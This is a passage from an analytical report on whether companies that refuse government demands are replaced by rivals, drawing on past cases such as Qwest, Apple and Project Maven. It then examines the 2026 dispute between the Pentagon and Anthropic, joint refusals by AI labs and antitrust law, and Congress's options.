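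OpenAI was an unusually easy target because it had the best-known chatbot, already faced a boycott campaign, and announced its deal within hours of the government punishing a competitor for refusing. Google signed two months later, when several companies had accepted similar terms and the choice between the lab that refused and the lab that took its place was less stark. A rival that waits may therefore avoid much of the anger, and the refusing lab may gain fewer customers. But the rival also starts later. OpenAI was on the Pentagon's systems by mid-March, while Google was still preparing to follow.

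## What happened when technology companies refused before?

Other technology companies had turned down governments before Anthropic did. After the September 11 attacks, the phone company Qwest declined to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its customers' call records. In 2010, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine. In 2016, Apple refused to help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's iPhone. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft put limits on selling facial recognition to American police.

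In each case someone else supplied at least part of what the government wanted.

| Case | What the government wanted | Who supplied it instead | How long that took | What the refuser lost or gained | Did the government change its demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, after 2001 | Call records, without a court order | Other phone companies, but only their own records | No wait; others started before Qwest's final refusal | Lost contracts alleged but unproven | It got a court order in 2006, after a cooperating company asked for one |
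| Google in China, 2010 | Censored search results | Mainly Baidu | No wait; Baidu already led the market | Market share fell from 35.6% to 19.6% in a year; kept its advertising business | No |
| Apple, 2016 | Help unlocking one iPhone | Azimuth Security | 41 days from the court order | Avoided a court ruling; no contract at stake | Dropped the case, later renewed the broader demand |
| Project Maven, 2018 | AI to analyse drone footage | Probably Microsoft and Amazon; later mainly Palantir | Microsoft's work began in 2019 | Gave up a $9 million contract that it expected to grow | No |
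| Facial recognition, 2020 | Software for police to buy | Clearview AI, NEC and others | No wait; they were already selling it | Microsoft had no police sales to lose | Congress considered limits |

### Did Qwest lose contracts for refusing?

The public learned of Qwest's refusal in 2006, when USA Today reported that phone companies had given the NSA records of millions of Americans' calls. According to passages of the article that EFF quoted, Qwest's lawyers had asked the NSA to take its request to the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance, and the agency refused. CBS News reported that a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, said Nacchio had concluded the requests broke telecommunications privacy law.

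The *NSA IG Report*, a secret 2009 working draft by the NSA's Office of the Inspector General that Edward Snowden leaked, identifies companies only by letter. In October 2001, NSA officials visited Companies A, B and C and told them that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed. Company A was supplying call records by November and Company B by February 2002. In early 2002, the agency also asked Company E for records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Company E's chief executive agreed on February 11, but talks continued into 2003 and its general counsel eventually refused.

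Company E is thought to be Qwest, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). If so, Nacchio agreed to this request and a company lawyer later overruled him. ExposeFacts' *Former NSA executive* reported that Nacchio has said he knew nothing about Qwest cooperating with the NSA during the Olympics.

No rival could fully replace Qwest, because each phone company held the records of its own network. AT&T might have a record of a call between one of its customers and one of Qwest's, but not of a call that stayed on Qwest's lines. Without Qwest, the NSA still had plenty of call records, but it probably lacked records of calls between Qwest customers.

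It took time to establish which companies had cooperated. USA Today later admitted that it could not show that BellSouth or Verizon had contracted with the NSA, according to CBS News' *USA Today Admits Error In NSA Story*. Members of Congress told the newspaper that AT&T and Verizon's subsidiary MCI had taken part, but that BellSouth and Verizon itself had not, according to the ACLU's *Lawmakers Confirm NSA Spying Program* (2006).

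Nacchio claimed that the government punished Qwest by denying it contracts. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) reports that he said he refused at a meeting on February 27, 2001. That was more than six months before the September 11 attacks, so he must have meant an earlier request than the one described in the inspector general's draft.

He had a strong motive to say this. A jury had convicted him of insider trading involving $52 million in stock sales, and a judge had sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Sentenced to 72 Months* (2007). Expecting large secret contracts would have given him an innocent reason to be optimistic about Qwest's finances when he sold his shares.

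Prosecutors answered that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group that won a big NSA computer contract in July 2001, five months after the meeting. That weakens the claim but does not refute it, because Qwest may have hoped for a larger role. According to emptywheel's *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*, Qwest's head of government sales gave conflicting accounts of whether the meeting had covered this contract. In a follow-up post, *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), emptywheel accepted that the NSA had asked for something Qwest considered illegal, but found it unclear whether Qwest had lost any business by refusing.

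The size of the contracts also weakens Nacchio's claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* mentions a contract worth $200 million, and Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* notes that the disputed contracts seem too small to explain his optimism. The claim was not properly tested because the trial jury never heard it.

The government eventually obtained the kind of court order Qwest had reportedly asked for, but it did so at the prompting of a company that had cooperated for years. After the New York Times exposed part of the surveillance programme in December 2005, that company, worried by the publicity, said it would rather be compelled by a court than keep relying on the president's authority. The surveillance court signed an order for the call records on May 24, 2006. The order limited who could see the records and required more oversight, but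 it let the NSA keep collecting them in bulk.

### What did Google lose in China?

Google announced on January 12, 2010, that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, after a cyberattack from China that also targeted the email accounts of human rights activists. The Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010) reprinted the statement, in which Google accepted that it might have to close its Chinese site and offices. On March 22, Google began sending mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) wrote that Chinese officials had told it self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement".

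The Chinese authorities had little reason to negotiate with Google. Baidu, a Chinese company that complied with the rules, had 58.4% of the search market at the end of 2009, compared with Google's 35.6%, according to figures from the research firm Analysys in AFP's *Baidu shares soar as net profit sharply higher* (2010). InternetNews' *What Happens if Google Quits China?* reported that Microsoft and Yahoo were complying too. A year later, Baidu had 75.5% and Google had 19.6%, according to AFP's *Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market* (2011).

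Google nevertheless said that its revenue in China had grown. *Google profile in China shrinking* (McDonald, 2011) reports both this claim and the fall in market share. Both can be true because the market nearly doubled in a year, to 3.85 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2010. If the shares measure revenue, Google took in about 755 million yuan that quarter, up from roughly 700 million a year earlier. With its old share it would have taken in 1.37 billion yuan, about $94 million more, although Baidu might have gained market share anyway. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 could hide a loss in the same way.

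Google could afford to lose its current revenue from China. Analysys put that revenue at $409 million for 2010, less than 1.5% of Google's worldwide total, and Google's chief legal officer called it "truly immaterial" in an interview quoted in ClickZ's *What's at Stake With Google's Threat to Withdraw From China?*. Google had more to lose in future sales. Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* (2010) estimated that closing the Chinese site completely could cost Google $2-4 billion over about five years.

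Google avoided that by compromising. Instead of redirecting users to its Hong Kong site automatically, it made them click a link, and in July 2010 the government renewed its licence, according to CIO Australia's *Google search share falls again in China*. Google kept its advertising offices, which were useful to Chinese businesses. But the portal Sina dropped Google's search engine, and a government newspaper reported that three Google units were under investigation for possible tax offences. Google said it had complied with the tax law. An analyst told McDonald that Chinese companies would "think twice" before working with Google, the same worry Anthropic's executives later had about defense contractors.

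### How did the FBI manage without Apple?

Apple resisted a court order, which is different from declining a contract. In December 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone used by one of the attackers but could not keep guessing its passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors obtained an order requiring Apple to help, and Apple asked the court to cancel it.

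*A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI unit responsible for the phone had asked other teams whether they already had a way in, but had not asked them to check with outside companies. The head of a second unit, which did hacking for national security cases, began contacting companies only after a managers' meeting on February 11. He knew that one company was almost 90% of the way to a solution, and he asked it to finish.

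The company came forward on March 16 and demonstrated its method to FBI leaders four days later. On March 28 the government told the court that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The FBI found nothing useful on the phone. The Next Web's *We finally know how the FBI unlocked the San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone* (2021) identifies the company as Azimuth Security, which charged $900,000.

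Some officials were disappointed that an outside company could replace Apple. The head of the first unit told the inspector general he was frustrated that the case against Apple could not go forward, and that he had asked his colleague why he had brought the company in. A senior FBI official feared that the unit head had kept quiet about a solution to win a court ruling. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability, but concluded that poor communication had delayed the search for a solution. The FBI disputed the delay and said the company had developed its method without prompting.

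Azimuth could unlock this phone in Apple's place, but it could not give the government a legal precedent for making manufacturers unlock other phones. Apple avoided an unfavourable ruling in 2016, but Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration* reported that by 2018 the Justice Department was again demanding access to encrypted data.

### Who took over Project Maven?

Google won its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, although the company expected it to grow far larger, according to The Intercept (2018). Employees protested when they found out, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

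Contract records suggest that several companies took over the work after Google left Project Maven. Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry found that Microsoft had started related work worth $30 million in 2019 and Amazon had started $20 million worth in 2020, Data Center Dynamics reported. These subcontracts do not mention Maven, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*, but Poulson linked them to it because others under the same ECS Federal deals do. Palantir is usually named as Google's replacement, as in The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019). In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson called that account "questionable" because the records did not show what Amazon and Microsoft were still doing.

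ECS Federal stayed on Maven throughout. Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion* lists three Maven contracts that the company received between September 2018 and February 2020. The Pentagon could therefore keep its main contractor and let it find other companies to do Google's part. Microsoft started between seven and nineteen months after Google's announcement, but Google was still finishing its contract for part of that time, so the gap between the two companies' work may have been much shorter.

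Poulson notes reports that the contributions of another replacement, Rebellion Defense, had failed. But the programme grew, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes a system that the US military had used to identify targets in real conflicts. Palantir was the main developer, with technology from Amazon, Microsoft and others. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from this platform in 2026.

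The refusal may also have hurt Google's chances of winning JEDI, a huge Pentagon cloud computing contract. Defense industry analysts told Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 that turning down more Maven work would not help Google's bid. Their prediction does not show that Google lost JEDI because of Maven. Google later won a small Pentagon contract for AI that processes aerial imagery, so the military did not permanently exclude it from similar work.

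### Did police lose access to facial recognition?

In June 2020, during protests over police killings of Black Americans, three companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days. IBM stopped selling the technology. It told Congress on June 8 that it objected to using facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*. Amazon barred police from using its product for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until the country had a law "grounded in human rights", according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020).

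The companies were withdrawing a product from police who wanted to buy it, and no government had demanded anything new from them. Two of the companies were openly asking for regulation. Amazon told Fortune (2020) that it hoped its moratorium would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

The three companies also gave up less than the headlines implied. Microsoft had not been selling facial recognition to police, according to Vox's *Big Tech Companies Back Away From Selling Facial Recognition to Police* (2020). Amazon did not say it would stop working with federal customers such as the FBI, and Consumer Reports named Clearview AI and the Japanese company NEC as other suppliers. Clearview alone had 2,400 police customers in the US and Canada. Most police forces already bought from less famous companies, so the three could withdraw at almost the same time without cutting off the supply.

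Democrats in Congress had introduced a bill that week that would have required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition on body camera footage. The bill was part of a response to the killings and the protests, and there is no good reason to credit the companies with it.

### How long did Google's weapons pledge last?

Google's decision to leave Maven led to a much broader promise. Its 2018 AI principles listed four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses contrary to international law and human rights. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces the principles to the outcry over Maven.

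The list was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google removed it on February 4, just over six and a half years after leaving Maven. The new principles promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The classified agreement that Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026 contained similar words about human oversight.

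James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, justified the change by saying that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Google also argued that democracies should lead in developing AI (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Trump's inauguration. Google may have been trying to please the new administration, but the timing is the only evidence for that. It cannot have been reacting to the punishment of Anthropic, which happened a year later.

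Microsoft and Amazon had apparently taken on Maven work by 2020, but Google kept its pledge on paper for another five years. By then the pledge was no longer keeping this kind of AI from the military, if it ever had, because Google's rivals were supplying it. Google was still giving up sales, which became more valuable as AI improved. Staff could reasonably have argued that the pledge was about what Google itself should build, regardless of what Microsoft did.

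Google also reconsidered its refusal in China. It later developed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for the Chinese market, but told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that it had stopped all work on it (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*). Google therefore reconsidered both of its refusals within a decade and reversed one of them, while both of the markets it had left kept growing.

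A company can also easily withdraw a voluntary pledge. Google wrote the list of banned applications and could delete it without anyone's consent. Anthropic's leaders could drop their two restrictions in much the same way, so the company's refusal in February 2026 is weak evidence of what it will sell in 2033.

### What made replacement easy or hard?

Replacement was easiest where a rival already sold a close substitute, as Baidu and Clearview AI did when their competitors withdrew. At Maven, the main contractor also stayed and could hire a replacement. Palantir was in a similar position when the Pentagon dropped Claude, but the switch still took months.

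Replacing a company that refused was hardest when it controlled something no one else had. Only Qwest had a complete set of its own call records. Apple was easier to work around, even though it controlled the iPhone's software, because the FBI wanted the data and did not much care how it got in. A government may find it has more alternatives if it defines its need as a result rather than as help from a particular company.

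Frontier models are more like search engines than call records, because rivals could supply a substitute. Claude's head start on the Pentagon's classified networks came from security approvals and early effort, which other labs could match.

A government that can legally force a company to cooperate does not need to replace it. The NSA started with voluntary help and later obtained a court order, while China made censorship a condition of operating a search engine there. A government that tries compulsion may neglect the alternatives, as the FBI unit did when it failed to ask outside companies for help.

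A company has less bargaining power when the government can turn to another supplier, but that alternative can protect the company in court. The government had told the judge that it needed Apple, so it no longer had a case once someone else unlocked the phone. Hegseth might have had a similar problem if he had used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic after saying that many other vendors could do the work.

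### Can these cases give a replacement rate?

In all five cases, someone supplied at least part of what the government wanted. This doesn't establish that refusing never works, because the count depends on what qualifies as a replacement. If a replacement has to supply the same thing, the count is four out of five, because no one is known to have supplied Qwest's own records. It is three out of four if we also leave out facial recognition, where no government had made a demand.

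Five cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample and all of them counted, a true replacement rate of 55% would produce five out of five about one time in 20. The cases are also not independent, because Google refused in two of them, and Microsoft and Amazon each refused in one and replaced the refuser in another.

A larger problem is that these cases are famous, and famous cases may be unrepresentative. Suppose companies refuse 20 demands, and the government finds a replacement for ten and drops the other ten. Journalists learn of eight of the replacements, because a new supplier leaves contract records, but only two of the dropped demands. The replacement rate among published cases would then be 80%, when the true rate was 50%. The published rate could also be too low, if governments tend to replace obscure suppliers without anyone noticing.

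The NSA inspector general's draft describes approaches to seven companies. Four supplied something, though one of them gave only minimal help. Company E declined, as did Company F, an internet provider worried about its legal liability. Company G wanted advice from outside lawyers, and the NSA dropped the request because it did not want more people to know the secret. USA Today's 2006 story made Qwest famous as the company that refused, but the other two cases stayed secret until the draft leaked. A reliable rate would require a list like this for many programmes, along with a record of what the government did after each refusal.

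## Can the labs refuse together?

A government that loses one supplier can usually find another, but not if every capable supplier refuses at once. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to stand with Anthropic. Neither company did, and antitrust law would have made a formal agreement between them risky.

### What did employees and companies do?

As Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the Department of playing on each company's fear that its rival would sign. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece 2026). They wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's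 *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

The open letter had nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google at an early count, according to The Decoder. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on Gemini. Hours after Altman announced OpenAI's deal, nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter, Hvylya reported, citing The Atlantic. By March 10, it had close to 900 signatures from the two companies, according to Fortune (2026).

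On March 9, Dean and other researchers at the two companies then asked the court to let them file a brief supporting Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026). They acted as individuals, so the brief committed neither employer to anything.

Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief the next day, asking Judge Lin to suspend the supply chain risk designation. It argued that the designation imposed "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks" on companies that had built products on Anthropic's models, GeekWire reported. A Microsoft spokesperson also said everyone wanted to keep AI from conducting mass domestic surveillance or starting a war without human control, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026).

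Microsoft had reasons to help Anthropic, since it owned part of the company and sold products that used Claude. It opposed the punishment but did not join the refusal, and it later became one of the Department's suppliers for classified networks.

At least one person left OpenAI over its deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, resigned in early March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Some reports called her OpenAI's head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later issued a correction saying someone else ran that division. OpenAI had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly (2026). A single resignation put little pressure on OpenAI. The threat of many might have had more effect, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace.

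Employees seem to have influenced what their companies asked for more than whether the companies signed. OpenAI reopened its contract within days, while staff and customers were protesting, and obtained stronger language on surveillance. Google began its April negotiations by asking for roughly the limits its employees wanted. But both companies accepted lawful use as the general standard.

### Why didn't shared views lead to a joint refusal?

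Hegseth gave Anthropic only three days, and OpenAI used them to negotiate. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on February 27 that more than 200 people had signed the letter, but by then the letter's call to "continue to refuse" no longer matched what OpenAI was doing.

The talks were also secret. The letter showed executives what their rivals' employees thought, but not what their rivals' executives would sign. Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits, but he could have meant either that he would refuse or that he would sign a contract mentioning those limits.

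A rough calculation shows how little such a statement reveals. Suppose Google initially thought OpenAI had a 50% chance of refusing, and that Altman would make his statement 90% of the time if he meant to refuse and 60% of the time if he meant to sign. After hearing him, Google should have raised its estimate to 60% (0.45 divided by 0.75). That is well below the 77% that made refusing worthwhile in the two-lab game with a concession.

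Personal distrust must have made this harder. Fortune reported that in the memo that leaked in March, Amodei accused Altman of offering "dictator-style praise to Trump". An executive who thinks this of a rival is unlikely to trust that rival's private assurances.

Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had trusted each other completely, they could not have achieved a complete refusal, because xAI had already agreed to supply Grok. A refusal by the three might still have won a concession. Defense officials doubted that Grok could do everything Claude did, so the Department would have faced a war with Iran with only an unproven substitute for Claude. But OpenAI and Google would have had to pass up their best chance to take over a competitor's work, and the concession might never have come.

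### When does a joint refusal break the law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that decides by itself to refuse a contract has made no such agreement, even if its rivals independently decide the same thing. Rivals can also lobby together for a new law, even one that would reduce competition. But they risk violating the Act if they agree to withhold their services until a customer changes its terms.

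For example, if Google had read Amodei's statement on February 26 and decided for its own reasons to refuse too, it would have faced little legal risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could also have written jointly to Congress asking for a ban on AI mass surveillance. But if their chief executives had agreed on a call that none of them would sign until the Pentagon dropped the "any lawful use" term, they would have risked prosecution, since breaking this law is a felony.

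The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In the early 1980s, Washington, D.C. paid private lawyers to defend people too poor to hire their own, and about 100 lawyers handled most of these cases. The city paid them $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. When they asked for more, the mayor sympathised but said he had no money.

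On September 6, 1983, about 90% of these lawyers stopped taking new cases. Nobody could replace them, because the public defenders had too many cases within days and other private lawyers, most of whom disliked criminal work, gave little help. Two weeks later the city raised the rate to $35 an hour, and the lawyers came back.

Their refusal worked because the city, unlike Anthropic's customer, had no other supplier. It was also illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, found that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. That was about as much as the city had spent on all such fees in 1982.

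The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that higher ones had given poor defendants better lawyers. It still ruled against the boycott, because competitors cannot excuse an agreement to withhold services by pointing to its social benefits.

The lawyers argued that they were only trying to influence legislation. The Court answered that competitors may lawfully lobby for a law that would restrict trade, because any restriction then comes from the government. But the lawyers had restricted trade themselves to get the law they wanted.

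### Would a refusal over use be different?

The Court relied heavily on the fact that the lawyers wanted more money. It contrasted them with Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment and who "sought no special advantage for themselves". In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the Court had held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of that boycott.

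Labs that refused to sell AI for mass surveillance could make a similar claim. They would be giving up revenue to protect other people, not asking for higher prices. The argument is serious, and the 1990 decision does not rule it out.

But the Mississippi boycotters were customers, while the labs compete with each other. A joint refusal would protect each lab from losing work to the others, which is a commercial benefit even if none of them sought it. In the two-lab game, that protection is part of the reason to refuse together. The Court also thought competition should decide the quality and safety of what a buyer gets, as well as the price, and a judge could say the same of permitted uses.

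The lawyers had said they were defending their clients' constitutional right to counsel. In a footnote, the Court said a sincere constitutional motive was not enough to protect a boycott, because government contractors could then avoid antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations". This is a particular problem for the labs, because a joint refusal to assist surveillance they considered lawful but unconstitutional in spirit would rest on such a theory.

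A court might examine a joint refusal by the labs more closely than the Supreme Court examined the lawyers' boycott in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Ass'n*. The Court condemned that boycott under a "per se" rule, which makes some agreements illegal without any inquiry into the participants' market power. If the labs refused over how their models would be used, a court might instead apply the "rule of reason", which requires it to examine an agreement's actual effects on competition. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected to condemning even the lawyers' boycott automatically.

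The appeals court in the same case would have required the FTC to prove that the lawyers had "significant market power". That test would not help the labs much, because a joint refusal strong enough to make the Pentagon back down would suggest that they had that power.

The government would also be both the target of the boycott and the enforcer of the antitrust laws. An administration that called one lab's refusal a supply chain risk would probably look closely at a refusal by several labs.

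### Can public statements amount to an agreement?

A lawsuit from September 2026 tests how far this risk extends. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which makes subscriptions worth less.

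*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead.

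The plaintiffs have not proved any of this. Executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and working together on safety is not necessarily an agreement to slow down. The admission that the companies worked together for several weeks probably helps the plaintiffs more than the public praise for Amodei's essay, though how much it helps depends on what the companies were working on.

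The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their complaint traces the alleged coordination to a July statement by senior employees at several labs. The employees mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support an international effort. More than 1,200 AI workers had joined that appeal by late July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

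If the same theory applied to government contracts, executives would have to be careful about supporting a rival's refusal. If Altman had answered Amodei's February statement by promising that OpenAI would refuse for as long as Anthropic did, a plaintiff could have called the exchange an offer and an acceptance. A statement like "We will not sell our models for this use" is safer because it does not depend on what other labs do. It also gives rivals some of the information they need to refuse.

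### Would an antitrust exemption help?

Some senators had already tried to reduce the legal risk by adding a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But when the subscribers sued in September, they noted in their complaint that Congress had not enacted one.

The administration is hostile to a broader antitrust exemption. The labs have asked Congress and regulators for protection that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of the industry are suspicious too, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call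 the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether competing labs should get special protection if they coordinate on safety. Most also opposed a formal exemption, but they saw more room for cooperation and wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a plan before they carry it out. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives the labs several ways to work together.

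None of this would clearly protect a joint refusal of a Pentagon contract. Labs could use a waiver for safety conversations to compare evidence that their models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and each could then decide for itself. But an agreement to turn down the Pentagon's terms goes beyond sharing evidence. The labs could ask the Justice Department for a review letter, but they would be asking the administration to approve a boycott of its own military.

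### Could Congress make a joint refusal unnecessary?

Congress could set by law the limits that the labs cannot safely agree on among themselves. If it prohibited AI mass surveillance of Americans, "any lawful use" would no longer include it, and a lab could sign the contract without allowing it. No rival could win the work by agreeing to allow it. The law would bind the Department even if it used an open model whose developer had no say in how it was used. The labs may also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has said antitrust law permits that kind of cooperation.

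Congress has made more progress on weapons than on surveillance. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- Human operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of how it selected targets.
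- The Department must test systems in realistic conditions and record failures and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also turn the Department's "appropriate levels of human judgment" policy into law. This would strengthen OpenAI's weapons clause, which depends on such rules.

But the committee did not adopt Anthropic's restriction, which ruled out supplying fully autonomous weapons until the technology became more reliable. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of such technologies. A weapon that chose and attacked its own targets might satisfy the draft if an operator could watch it and intervene.

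The draft is weaker on surveillance. It is based largely on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those other Democratic senators had proposed. Purchased data was the final sticking point in Anthropic's talks, so a general promise to respect privacy would leave the main dispute unresolved.

By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate committee's rules were therefore a proposal that the two chambers could still change or drop. That month, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits.

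Congress could also protect suppliers from retaliation, for example by amending the 2018 supply chain act so that refusing a contract term is not enough to justify a designation. The Senate committee's AI provisions, as the Arms Control Association describes them, regulate the Department's systems, not its treatment of suppliers. For now, a lab's protection depends mainly on the courts, which have disagreed.

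A rule against retaliation would make refusing safer, but it would not stop a rival from taking the contract. In the two-lab game where customers reward a lab for refusing when its rival does not, one lab refuses once the penalty is gone, but the other still supplies the government. This kind of law would most benefit a lab that mainly wants to avoid taking part, but stopping the surveillance itself would require a ban.

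Neither kind of law could have come in time for a three-day ultimatum. A ban would also depend on how the Department's lawyers interpreted it, and outsiders would struggle to check compliance on classified networks.

### Why was the cryptography request different?

In early December 2026, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found through their research, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

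The two companies responded on December 5 with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The Pentagon needed only one capable lab to accept its contract terms, but a research pause works only if every capable lab stops. If OpenAI paused and Anthropic continued, Anthropic could still make the discoveries that worried the agency, so one lab's agreement could not make up for the other's refusal.

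Suppose each lab independently has a 70% chance of agreeing to whatever the government asks. With two labs, the government has a 91% chance of finding at least one supplier, but only a 49% chance of getting both to pause a line of research. With four labs, its chance of finding a supplier rises to 99%, and its chance of a complete pause falls to 24%. Competition between labs therefore makes it easier for the government to buy a service and harder for it to stop research.

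The commercial incentives also differ. A lab gains revenue by accepting a contract its rival refused, but it may fall behind if it pauses alone. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had less reason to undercut each other than in February. They could also address part of the agency's concern by restricting access to their findings without accepting the whole request, whereas Hegseth had left Anthropic no way to compromise.

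Even a pause by both labs might not have been enough. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. A Chinese developer could find the same weakness in a code, even though it could not have taken over Claude's work on the Pentagon's classified networks.
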